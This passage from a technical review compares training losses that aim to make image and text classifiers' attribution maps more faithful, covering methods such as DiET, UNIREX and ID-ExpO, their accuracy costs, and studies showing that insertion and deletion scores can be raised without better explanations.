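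Chan and colleagues also ran a user study, with five annotators and 50 sentences from SST. Without highlighting, the annotators named the correct sentiment 92.0% of the time. This fell to 81.2% when they saw the words that other people had annotated as important. With highlights from the version of UNIREX that has a separate explainer, they correctly guessed the classifier's prediction 83.6% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the classifier's prediction is sometimes wrong. Still, the study gives no evidence that the highlights helped people, whereas ExpO's explanations helped on a task that required acting on them.

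### Making the masked-out features irrelevant

Masking part of an image can change a classifier's prediction even when that part is irrelevant, such as the sky behind a camel. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) address this problem in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* with Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), which retrains the classifier so that masking irrelevant regions does not change its prediction.

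Nobody knows in advance which regions are irrelevant, so DiET alternates between looking for them and retraining. It starts with a mask for each image that keeps everything. With the classifier fixed, it adjusts each mask to minimise

size of the mask + λ1 × |f(x) − f(masked x)|

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. DiET then rounds the mask values to 0 or 1, keeps the masks fixed, and trains the classifier to minimise

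|f(x) − f(masked x)| + λ2 × |f_old(x) − f(x)|

where f_old is the original classifier. It repeats the cycle several times with smaller and smaller masks. During training, the replacement value is a single colour for the whole image, drawn at random from around the average colour of the dataset. None of these terms uses the correct label.

The last term, which ties the new classifier to the old one, distinguishes DiET from the other methods. On three image datasets, the two classifiers gave the same prediction for at least 99.5% of unmasked images. This partly answers the objection that a retrained classifier's explanation describes a different model, although the two could still use different features.

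To address this, Bhalla and colleagues controlled what the original classifier could use by adding a small, barely visible patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled "normal". To confirm that the classifier relied only on the patch, they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. A faithful map should highlight the patch, so they measured the overlap between the two, where 1 is a perfect match. DiET scored 0.821, while FullGrad, the best of the gradient-based explainers, scored 0.528 and Grad-CAM scored 0.000.

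On a harder version of MNIST, with a coloured background, noise and small decoy digits, DiET's overlap with the main digit was 0.461, compared with 0.389 for FullGrad, 0.295 for Grad-CAM and 0.465 for the self-explaining B-cos networks. A classifier may need only part of a digit to recognise it, so these figures are weaker evidence about faithfulness than the X-ray results.

The researchers also tried to fool the explanation methods by training classifiers with an extra loss that concentrated the input gradients in the top left corner of every image, whatever the classifier used. On the X-rays, FullGrad's overlap dropped to 0.004, while DiET's was still 0.631. Methods that search for a mask that preserves the output are apparently much harder to mislead this way than methods that read off gradients.

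These comparisons change both the explainer and the classifier, so they don't show how much the retraining contributed. Two other results help a little to separate the two effects. When Bhalla and colleagues masked the regions known to be irrelevant in the harder MNIST, the original classifier's output changed by 0.107 and the DiET classifier's by only 0.027, so the retraining did make the classifier less sensitive to masking. DiET's maps also generally beat the gradient-based ones when tested on the original classifier, so they were not suited only to the new one.

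Like saliency guided training, DiET never rewards the classifier for changing its prediction when the input is masked. Bhalla and colleagues prove that DiET's masks recover exactly the informative region under ideal conditions. One condition is that the informative features are not redundant, which the horse classifier violates because it accepts either the animal or the tag. The penalty on mask size would favour keeping only the tag, because the tag covers fewer pixels and the output would stay the same. The resulting map would leave out the animal even though the classifier could still recognise it.

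The researchers tested this by masking parts of CelebA photographs, which the classifier sorted into three hair colours. Masking the most important 20% of the image lowered accuracy to 77.2%, compared with 96.5% for a random 20%. Masking the most important 80% lowered it to 33.9%, about what guessing would achieve if the three colours were equally common. With the least important 80% masked, accuracy was still 96.0%. On this dataset, the low-ranked regions alone gave the classifier little useful information.

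DiET's main practical drawback is that it needs the training images and full access to the classifier. In a small test on the harder MNIST, retraining on 1,500 unlabelled images worked nearly as well as retraining on the full training set. With 90% of each picture masked, the accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 97.7% for the full set.

### What each loss rewards

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced REGEX, another text method that masks words but does not train on the classifier's output for the masked text. REGEX ranks words by integrated gradients, masks the lowest-ranked ones, and trains the classifier's attention weights to match the attributions on both the full and the masked text. Other terms in the loss make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. The researchers report better comprehensiveness and sufficiency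 across six datasets and five explainers, with training taking 2.1 times as long. Because REGEX combines several changes, these results alone don't show whether the masking, the attention loss or the added robustness was responsible.

The table compares the losses, with ID-ExpO for reference.

| Method | Change to the training input | Rewards keeping the answer on the top features | Rewards losing the answer without them |
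|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, fidelity | Random noise on the features | No | No |
| ExpO, stability | Random noise on the features | No | No |
| REGEX | Low-ranked words masked, small deliberate distortions | No | No |
| Saliency guided training | Low-gradient features replaced | Yes | No |
| DiET | Random plain colour outside the mask | Yes | No |
| UNIREX | Top words removed, or only top words kept | Yes | Yes |
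| ID-ExpO | Top features faded out, or the rest faded out | Yes | Yes |

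## What the losses cost in accuracy

UNIREX and ID-ExpO both train a classifier to become less confident in its original prediction when the top-ranked features are removed. This requires it to ignore the evidence in the rest of the input. If that evidence was useful, accuracy should fall, and most on tasks where the useful evidence is widely spread.

### Why accuracy should fall

Suppose a photograph belongs to one of two classes and consists of nine patches, each of which indicates the correct class 70% of the time, independently of the others. A classifier that follows the majority of all nine patches is correct about 90% of the time, while one that follows the majority of only three is correct about 78% of the time.

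The deletion loss conflicts with accuracy. After the top three patches are removed, the other six still give the right answer 84% of the time (with a coin toss when they split evenly), so a classifier that uses every available patch gets a poor deletion score. It can improve the score by ignoring those six patches, but if it also ignores them in whole pictures, its accuracy drops to 78%. The insertion loss alone does not force this drop, because a classifier could learn to answer from three patches when only three are shown and still use all nine in whole pictures.

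The deletion loss does not reduce accuracy on other pictures. If one patch determines the class, or if all nine patches always indicate the same class, a classifier can ignore most of the picture and be just as accurate.

The drop in accuracy also depends on how far down the pixel ranking the losses go. ID-ExpO's losses cover either the first 50% or the first 30% of the pixels, and 30% is the harsher setting. At 50%, the deletion inputs lack about a quarter of their pixels on average. At 30%, they lack only about 15%, so the loss penalises the classifier for recognising pictures that are mostly intact. The insertion inputs also become harder, because they keep about 15% of the pixels on average instead of 25%.

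### The ID-ExpO experiments

Yoshikawa and Iwata tested ID-ExpO on two datasets of small photographs and six tables of numerical data, including ones on steel plate faults and red wine quality.

| | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Six tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 40,000 | 4,500 | 350 to 1,400 each |
| Validation examples | 10,000 | 500 | 50 to 200 each |
| Test examples | 10,000 | 8,000 | 100 to 400 each |
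| Classes | 10 | 10 | 2 to 100 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | Two hidden layers of 256 units |
| Explainers | LIME, Grad-CAM | LIME, Grad-CAM | LIME, KernelSHAP |

They first trained each network in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it in four ways: with ID-ExpO, with the fidelity and stability versions of ExpO, and with cross-entropy alone. For the tables, they repeated everything on five random splits of the data and averaged the results.

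Yoshikawa and Iwata replaced ExpO's random noise with random masks so that it also works on images. Their fidelity version therefore measures LIME's error on masked copies, and their stability version penalises the classifier for changing its output when random parts of the input are masked. The stability penalty works against a good deletion score, so ID-ExpO can be expected to beat that version on deletion.

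### Choosing between accuracy and the explanation scores

Each method has settings that somebody must choose, and the choice affects how much accuracy it appears to cost. Yoshikawa and Iwata chose the settings that gave the highest value, on the validation data, of

selection score = η × accuracy + insertion score + (1 − deletion score)

The accuracy weight η is normally 2, so accuracy can contribute at most 2 points, the same as the two explanation scores combined. The researchers describe this as giving prediction and explanation equal weight.

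An invented pair of models shows how much depends on η.

| | Accuracy | Insertion score | Deletion score | Selection score, η = 2 | Selection score, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.14 | 4.06 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 3.16 | 4.04 |

Compared with model A, model B gains a total of 0.10 on the two explanation scores and loses 0.04 in accuracy, so their ranking flips when accuracy has a weight of 2.5. Model A wins with a weight of 3, but with a weight of 2 the winner is model B, even though it makes 50% more errors.

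Terms with equal maximums can also have unequal influence on which model is selected. If the candidate models differ by 0.02 in accuracy and by 0.20 in insertion score, the insertion score will determine the choice at every weight η the researchers tried. They varied η from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5 and plotted the model selected at each value. When they say that ID-ExpO keeps its accuracy, they are mostly referring to η = 3.

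The weakest setting for the insertion and deletion losses, 0.001, is close to plain fine-tuning, so a selection that favours accuracy can pick a model trained almost without those losses. However, early stopping used η = 2 throughout, so even the models selected with η = 3 came from runs stopped using a score that favours accuracy less. ID-ExpO also had more settings to choose from, with 12 combinations for each explainer and cut-off, compared with six for each version of ExpO and two for plain fine-tuning.

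### Results on photographs

On CIFAR-10, ID-ExpO had the best insertion and deletion scores for both LIME and Grad-CAM when the losses and tests covered 50% of the pixels. With η = 3, its accuracy was comparable to plain fine-tuning's, and its explanation scores were still better. Yoshikawa and Iwata describe its accuracy at the 50% setting as comparable or slightly lower across both image datasets.

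At 30%, ID-ExpO was less accurate than both the other methods and its own 50% version. Yoshikawa and Iwata conclude that the losses were too strong because they pushed the network to classify images from 30% of the pixels. We would expect this pattern from the nine-patch example.

The other exception is that ID-ExpO did not clearly beat the other methods on insertion and deletion scores with Grad-CAM on STL-10. The paper does not explain why. Grad-CAM's map has 36 cells on STL-10, compared with 64 on CIFAR-10, and the network had about a ninth as many training images, so either difference could have contributed. The main text calls the results at 30% and on STL-10 "similar" to those on CIFAR-10 at 50%, and both exceptions appear only in the appendix.

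Yoshikawa and Iwata plot these accuracies without listing the values, so the exact difference behind "comparable" is unclear. They do report that an adversarially robust network with 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was no more accurate than the ID-ExpO network.

Because averages can hide what happens to individual images, the researchers compared each image's Grad-CAM scores before and after fine-tuning for 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the first two.

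| Method | Both scores improved | Both scores worsened | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-ExpO | 57.8% | 6.9% | 35.3% |
| ExpO, stability | 41.9% | 6.7% | 51.4% |
| ExpO, fidelity | 38.7% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6% | 11.1% | 54.3% |

Plain fine-tuning improved both scores about three times as often as it worsened both, although nothing in its loss concerns explanations. The effect of ID-ExpO's losses is therefore best measured by the gap of 23 percentage points between 57.8% and 34.6%. The sampling error on 1,000 images is only about 3 points either way, so the researchers' choice of images doesn't explain the gap. But they describe no repeated training runs on the photographs, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

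The second column is less favourable to ID-ExpO. ID-ExpO's 6.9% is well below the 11.1% of plain fine-tuning, but both versions of ExpO did about as well. All three methods train on masked pictures, which may be enough to prevent most of the deterioration regardless of how the loss uses them. The table also counts only the direction of each change, so an image whose scores barely moved counts as much as one whose scores improved greatly.

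### Results on tables

On all six tables, ID-ExpO had better insertion and deletion scores than the other methods at every accuracy weight. With η = 3, its accuracy was generally comparable to theirs or slightly lower.

Yoshikawa and Iwata discuss one tabular dataset in more detail, which contains 1,941 steel plates with seven types of fault. With LIME as the explainer, ID-ExpO had the best explanation scores, and a paired t-test found no significant difference in accuracy between the methods. With only five splits, such a test can easily miss a real loss. If the difference in accuracy between two methods had a standard deviation of 2 points across the splits, the average loss would have to reach about 2.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

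Yoshikawa and Iwata's account of the steel plates results with KernelSHAP is inconsistent. They write that ID-ExpO's accuracy was "superior" to that of the other methods, but then explain why KernelSHAP may have harmed it. The explanation makes sense only if accuracy fell, so "superior" is probably a slip for "inferior". They say results were similar on other tabular datasets, and there they do report that accuracy fell with KernelSHAP, for example on a chemicals dataset and the red wine dataset, both at the 30% setting.

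These losses have two possible causes. One is that 30% is too little. On the wine table it amounts to three or four measurements, and a classifier may well predict worse from so few. The other, which the researchers suspect, is the numerical instability that KernelSHAP's tiny weights produce. They mention no comparable loss for LIME on the same tables at the same 30%, which supports their suspicion.

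The wine table also shows that, for many wines, LIME gave the features larger positive or negative scores after ID-ExpO than after plain fine-tuning. Yoshikawa and Iwata attribute this to the classifier giving its important features more influence, and they argue that users will find the resulting explanations clearer.

### What small experiments leave open

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each have ten broad classes, and one object usually fills much of the frame, so half the picture is often enough to tell a ship from a dog. A classifier that has to separate 200 species of bird may need the bill, the wing pattern and the colour of the legs together, and some diseases leave faint signs all over a scan. Losses that reward a decision from a few regions could reduce accuracy far more on such tasks than on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

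Larger networks might lose less accuracy. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and the networks for the tables have roughly 100,000, so both are small by current standards. A bigger network may have enough spare capacity to learn to handle masked pictures without getting worse at whole ones, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

This is hard to test on ImageNet because of the computation required. If LIME needed as many forward passes per image as on CIFAR-10, one epoch over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 280 million forward passes. Grad-CAM needs far fewer, but ID-ExpO showed no gains with it on STL-10.

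The experiments also measure accuracy only on held-out examples from the same collections. UNIREX's larger drops on Yelp and Amazon reviews suggest that testing on other collections could matter. A classifier that has learned to rely on fewer cues may lose more accuracy when pictures from a new source lack those cues. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, so it would be easy to run the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on shrunken STL-10 photographs and check whether ID-ExpO loses more accuracy than plain fine-tuning.

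The best evidence from larger models comes from a different loss, described in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the idea that a classifier should use the same parts of an object when the picture is flipped or rotated. For each training photograph, a search selects regions one at a time, favouring those that support the prediction on their own and leave little support behind when removed. The search stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. The loss then trains the classifier to rank the corresponding regions first in the transformed picture.

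On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this improved a vision transformer's insertion score by 52.1% and its deletion score by 62.2%, while accuracy fell by only 0.28 percentage points. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the accuracy of two convolutional networks fell by at most 0.30 points on ordinary photographs and rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points on transformed ones.

The result may not carry over to ID-ExpO, because Jiao and colleagues train only on photographs that the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence and for which a small area is enough. Their loss therefore doesn't directly push the classifier to rely on a smaller area in pictures where the evidence is spread out. ID-ExpO applies its losses to every training image, including those for which the classifier needs the whole frame. Applying them only where a few regions already suffice might save some accuracy, but it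 would leave the explanations of the harder pictures unchanged.

A loss on attribution maps need not reduce accuracy. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They added a loss that rewards the network when the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped slice matches the original map after the same cropping or flipping. Accuracy rose from 93.63% to 94.87%, but the researchers don't treat this as a real improvement because it is smaller than the variation between their five groups of patients. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, while the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41.

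This loss never rewards the classifier for failing when part of the slice is missing, so it does not push the network to discard evidence. Accuracy did not fall and the deletion score got worse, which both fit this explanation, but one dataset and one random seed are thin support. Akter and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone selected, can predict the tumour type in this dataset. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate on it while relying on the wrong evidence.

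### A similar conflict in language models

Researchers have found a conflict between faithfulness and accuracy in a different kind of explanation, the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method called REMUL. One model writes out its reasoning, and three "listener" models receive only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it and continue to their own answers. The first model earns a reward whenever a listener reaches the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

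Training on this reward alone lowered average accuracy across four reasoning benchmarks by 3.2 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 points for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It also made the models acknowledge more often that a hint in the question had changed their answer, which is one of the study's measures of faithfulness. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered the acknowledgment rate by 1.8 points. Training on the sum of the two rewards left both models slightly worse on average than before training, in both accuracy and acknowledgment rate.

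Training for the two goals separately worked better. Sivakumaran and colleagues first trained each model on the listeners' reward, then fine-tuned a small set of additional weights on the correct answers, leaving the reasoning text out of the loss. Accuracy rose by 1.8 and 1.5 points over the original models, and admissions rose by 2.5 points. ID-ExpO adds all its objectives into one sum, like the unsuccessful combined reward, but the two settings differ too much to infer that separate stages would help an image classifier.

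The researchers also rewarded the admissions directly. The models then admitted to using hints far more often than under any other training, but their accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Qwen3-14B also did worse on all four benchmarks by the study's two other measures of faithfulness, which test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

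## How a score can rise without a better explanation

ID-ExpO improved insertion and deletion scores on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement matters only if better scores mean more faithful attribution maps. Some researchers argue that optimising such a score directly is the sensible way to get good explanations, but others have raised the scores sharply without improving the explanations.

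### The case for optimising the score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue that every such test defines a best explanation, the map that scores highest on it. They ask why anyone who accepts the score as a measure of quality would use LIME or another explainer that pursues a different goal, instead of searching for the best-scoring map.

On some tests, an existing explainer already gets the best possible score. One test removes each word on its own and measures how well the attribution map's ranking of the words matches the resulting drops in the output. Occlusion scores each word by exactly that drop, so its correlation is always 1. But a map with a perfect score can still explain the output poorly. In the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing any one adjective may change nothing, so occlusion could give all three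 a score near zero.

Conversely, for any explainer, we can build a test that gives it the top score by grading every map on how close it is to that explainer's map. A top score therefore means little unless there is an independent reason to trust the test.

Zhou and Shah tested their idea on a network that judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They searched for the word order with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every step. A sentence of 19 words, the average length, has about 120 quadrillion possible orders, so they used a beam search. It tries every word in first place, then every remaining word in second place, and so on, keeping only the 100 best partial orders at each stage.

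The search scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, against 0.682 for LIME, the best of the five existing explainers tested, and 0.218 for a random order. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the search scored 0.020 and LIME 0.033. The search was also slightly faster, taking 4.37 seconds per sentence against LIME's 4.75. A version that kept only one partial order at each stage took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.717.

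The obvious objection is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah checked for this in three ways.

The first checks were tests that the search had not optimised for. The search's maps needed the fewest removals to change the prediction (25.2% of the words, against 28.1% for LIME), but they did worse than LIME's on the correlation test (0.438 against 0.527). These tests also work by removing words, so they are not fully independent of the score that the search optimised.

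They then shuffled the word orders slightly. If the search had exploited flukes, such as a word that matters only in one half-deleted sentence, shuffling should have ruined its scores. The search's comprehensiveness score fell a little faster than the other explainers' but remained the highest.

Finally, they gave the sentences random new labels and planted text that revealed the new label, so a classifier could do well only by using the planted text. The table shows the share of planted or swapped words that each explainer ranked at the top.

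| Planted text | Search | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, in both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| One word, in one class only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| A whole sentence, in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| A whole sentence, in one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Swapped common words, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Swapped common words, in one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

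The search clearly outperforms LIME only when one class contains a planted sentence. Removing that sentence turns the text into a typical example of the other class, so the words that matter most in the test are also the ones the classifier uses. Elsewhere the search does about as well as LIME, so optimising the score did no obvious harm but brought little benefit.

These results come from one classifier and one set of short sentences. The search could change only the order of about 19 words, not the classifier. Raising the score without improving the explanation is much easier when the classifier can change too.

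### A classifier that recognises masked text

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency by changing only how a classifier responds to masked text. Masked text is easy to recognise because the few highlighted words don't form sentences on their own, and a review without them has gaps. They trained a second network, the case detector, to tell whole texts from masked ones. For masked texts, it also identifies whether the highlighted words were kept or removed, and which class they were meant to explain.

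They then wrapped the original classifier in a simple set of rules:

- If the input is a whole text, return the original classifier's output.
- If it contains only the highlighted words, give the explained class a probability of 1.
- If the highlighted words are missing, give the explained class a probability of 0.

Suppose the original classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on a whole review and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapped classifier also gives 0.7 on the whole review, but 0 without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, although the prediction and the highlights have not changed.

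Hsia and colleagues highlighted the top 10% of words and reversed the sign of sufficiency, so that a higher score is better on both measures. The table shows their results on Movies, a set of film reviews.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both scores, original | Sum of both scores, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
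| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The two scores cannot add up to more than 1. Let c be the classifier's confidence on the whole text, k its confidence on the highlighted words alone, and r its confidence on the rest. Then

comprehensiveness = c − r

sufficiency (sign reversed) = k − c

sum = k − r

The confidence on the whole text cancels out in the sum. Since k and r are probabilities, the sum is largest when k is 1 and r is 0, which the wrapper is designed to produce. The sum falls short of this maximum mainly because the detector makes mistakes. On Movies, the detector was right 85.0% to 93.7% of the time, depending on the explainer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the detector for LIME was right 99.8% of the time and the sum reached 1.00.

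Most of the improvement came from comprehensiveness because it had more room to rise. On Movies, the original classifier's confidence averaged 85.8% on the highlighted words alone, already close to the ideal of 100%. With those words removed, its confidence still averaged 77.7%, far from the ideal of 0%.

Random highlights scored higher on the wrapped classifier than every real explainer did on the original classifier, even though choosing words at random gives no information about a classifier. The paper lists identical random scores for Movies and BoolQ, which may be a copying error, but the pattern holds on other datasets. On MultiRC, for example, comprehensiveness for random highlights rose from 0.10 to 0.75.

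Comparing each explainer with random highlights would have revealed most of the trick. On the Movies dataset, the margin by which attention beat random highlights on comprehensiveness rose only from 0.17 to 0.24, while LIME's margin fell from 0.37 to 0.17. The comparison is rough because each explainer had its own wrapper.

The wrapper also undermines the reasoning behind the test, which is that a low probability after removal means the remaining text contains little evidence for the class. The detector has to identify the class from the remaining text before the wrapper can set its probability to 0, so a low probability here means that this text still contains enough evidence to identify the class.

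The wrapper did not change the F1 score, a measure of prediction quality, on Movies or BoolQ. On the other datasets F1 fell by at most 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes mistook a whole text for a masked one. The claim that the explanations stay the same is most secure for attention and integrated gradients. LIME queries the classifier on masked copies, so a wrapper that reacted to those copies could change LIME's explanations too.

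One possible defence is to score the highlights with a different model. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the correct label from the highlighted words. The wrapper trick fails here because the original classifier is never run on the masked text. But Hsia and colleagues still obtained high EVAL-X scores by taking the classifier's prediction and highlighting the words in the text that are most typical of that class in the training data. The evaluator predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time from ten highlighted words and 92.4% of the time from 100, almost matching the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%. The highlights revealed the classifier's prediction but contained no information about how the classifier had reached it.

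### Maps that exploit a frozen classifier

A score can also mislead when the classifier stays the same. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and McMillan used frozen image classifiers to search for the map with the best insertion score for each photograph. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), uses five soft masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the photograph, each contained in the next larger one. It adjusts the masks by gradient descent to raise the score of the predicted class, then averages them into one map.

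The table shows results for ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns are for the channel and black-image tests, and the last two rows are for versions of EQO with a remedy called ClipGrad, all explained below.

| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score | Share of insertion score left in the channel test | Success on black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% | Not tested |
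| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% | Not tested |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| EQO with relaxed ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.1% |

EQO's insertion score is far better than Grad-CAM's, but its deletion score is worse. The two tests can conflict when features interact, so this alone doesn't prove that EQO's maps are wrong. The maps also look wrong, with the highest-ranked pixels scattered across the image in small fragments. But appearance only shows how plausible a map is, so Zhang and McMillan examined the network's internals.

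A channel is one of the coarse grids that a layer produces, and ResNet50's last block has 2,048 of them. The channel test starts with the whole photograph and switches off channels one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability the most, until that probability has halved. It then repeats the insertion test with those channels still off. If the restored pixels raise the probability through the channels that supported the original prediction, the insertion score should fall sharply.

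Grad-CAM kept 43% of its insertion score. EQO kept 82%, which suggests that its masked inputs produced the right answer mostly through other channels. Zhang and McMillan call this "pathway rerouting". As a control on VGG16, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels, and every method kept about 99% of its score. The large drops for ordinary explainers therefore depend on which channels the test switches off, not on how many.

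A high share could also arise without rerouting, because EQO pushes the raw class score as high as it can, and a probability near 1 can stay high even when that score falls a lot. In a two-class problem, cutting a raw-score lead from 6 to 3 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953, while cutting it from 2 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.269. Part of EQO's 82% could come from this effect. However, activity in ResNet50's last block was less similar to its activity on the whole photograph with EQO (cosine similarity 0.59) than with ordinary explainers (about 0.70 for the Grad-CAM variants), which supports the rerouting explanation.

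Zhang and McMillan also ran EQO on a completely black picture, using it to produce each of 999 classes in turn. The replacement value was mid-grey, so the mask could only mix black with grey. ResNet50 predicted the requested class 97.1% of the time. The picture contained no object, so the evidence must have come from the mask's own pattern. This doesn't prove that EQO's maps of real photographs work entirely this way, but it shows that a sufficiently flexible mask can create evidence instead of revealing it.

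ClipGrad, the proposed remedy, limits how EQO can improve its masks. At each layer, ClipGrad compares each unit's current value with its value on the whole photograph. The strict version discards any part of the gradient that would push the unit further from that value, in either direction. The relaxed version only stops EQO from activating units that were inactive on the whole photograph. The network's weights and the way it processes a picture stay the same.

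Both versions brought the channel result back into the range of ordinary explainers and nearly eliminated the successes on black images. They also had better insertion and deletion scores than Grad-CAM on ResNet50. But much of EQO's original lead in insertion disappeared, which suggests that much of that lead had come from rerouting.

A third version of ClipGrad shows why one internal test is not enough. On VGG16, its channel result was 42%, close to that of ordinary explainers, but it still produced the requested class from 95.2% of black images.

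Zhang and McMillan acknowledge several limits. The channel test can rank methods, but no threshold separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. Its results depend on which layer the researcher tests and when they stop switching channels off, and setting channels to zero can put the network in an unnatural state. A version for vision transformers, which masks image patches instead of channels, did not separate EQO from the other methods well. EQO kept 45% of its score, while two existing explainers kept 47% and 46%. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the exploit only for insertion with plain-colour and blurred replacements.

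EQO's failure doesn't contradict Zhou and Shah's results. Their search could only keep or remove whole words, and it optimised both scores together. EQO could adjust about 50,000 pixels continuously and optimised insertion alone, so it had far more freedom to create artificial patterns. ID-ExpO is closer to the word search in that its maps have only 36 or 64 separate values, but it can also change millions of weights in the classifier, which neither the word search nor EQO could do.

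### What carries over to a fine-tuned classifier

Hsia and colleagues wrote the wrapper's responses by hand, and Zhang and McMillan left the classifier unchanged, so neither group trained a classifier with insertion and deletion losses. Yoshikawa and Iwata's losses, however, directly reward a classifier for behaving like the wrapper, with high confidence on one kind of masked input and low confidence on another. The losses do not measure whether the classifier uses the same evidence on whole pictures.

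In the nine-patch example, a classifier that relied on only three patches got a better deletion score but was less accurate. A second classifier could improve the deletion score without losing accuracy if it used all nine patches in whole pictures and its confidence dropped only when the top patches were missing. A map showing three patches would then get an excellent score while leaving out six patches that the classifier uses.

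The cross-entropy term favours this second classifier because it is more accurate on whole pictures. So when ID-ExpO keeps its accuracy, a few regions may have been enough to identify the object, or the classifier may have learned to treat masked pictures differently. Accuracy on whole pictures cannot show which happened.

The classifier might not need to recognise the top features. ID-ExpO's losses cover at most half of the ranking, so with hard masks the insertion inputs show up to half of the picture and the deletion inputs show at least half. Soft masks make this difference less sharp but usually don't remove it. A classifier could therefore score well by losing confidence whenever a picture is mostly visible but has some parts missing, and almost any map would then get a good deletion score.

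Fine-tuning may not go this far, because Hsia and colleagues used a separate network only to detect masked text, while ID-ExpO fine-tunes a single classifier with low learning rates and small weights on the new losses. Still, detection may be easy to learn, since Hsia and colleagues' detectors needed only three passes through the training data.

Running the insertion and deletion tests on the fine-tuned classifier with random orders would help, because a general reaction to missing parts would improve the scores for random orders too. Yoshikawa and Iwata compare ID-ExpO with other training methods but not with random orders. The channel test would also help, by showing whether the fine-tuned classifier's confidence on insertion inputs depends on the channels it uses for whole pictures. ClipGrad would not solve the problem, because it restrains the search for a map and does not affect how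 a classifier learns to respond.

### Evidence from classifiers trained in other ways

No published study appears to show a classifier learning the wrapper's full behavior from an insertion or deletion loss. The closest evidence comes from the version of UNIREX that scored words at random. It beat normal training on comprehensiveness even though its highlights explained nothing, but the effect was much smaller than the wrapper's, and sufficiency got worse.

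Scores can also change a lot when training includes no explanation term. In *Robust Infidelity* (2023), Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz masked words in order of importance until the classifier changed its prediction, and gave higher scores to classifiers that needed fewer masked words. They then trained the classifiers on adversarial examples, which are texts altered slightly to fool a classifier. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the score of one network (BERT) on unaltered comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the kind of attack used to make the examples. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, BERT scored 49.1 before this training and between 45.4 and 49.9 after it.

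A higher score on toxicity data is not clearly an improvement. Most comments in these datasets are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so a good classifier should keep its prediction. On comments from Wikipedia, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa, a similar network, scored 11.8, although both did the task about equally well. On 86% of the texts, RoBERTa kept the same prediction however many words the researchers masked. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" and advise against using it to compare different classifiers.

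Scores can rise even when the maps are perfect both before and after training, because the best possible score differs between models. In an example from *Normalized AOPC*, exactly correct maps get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a linear model whose features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.90 for one whose features contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If fine-tuning turned the first model into the second, the explanations would look more faithful only because the model relied on fewer features.

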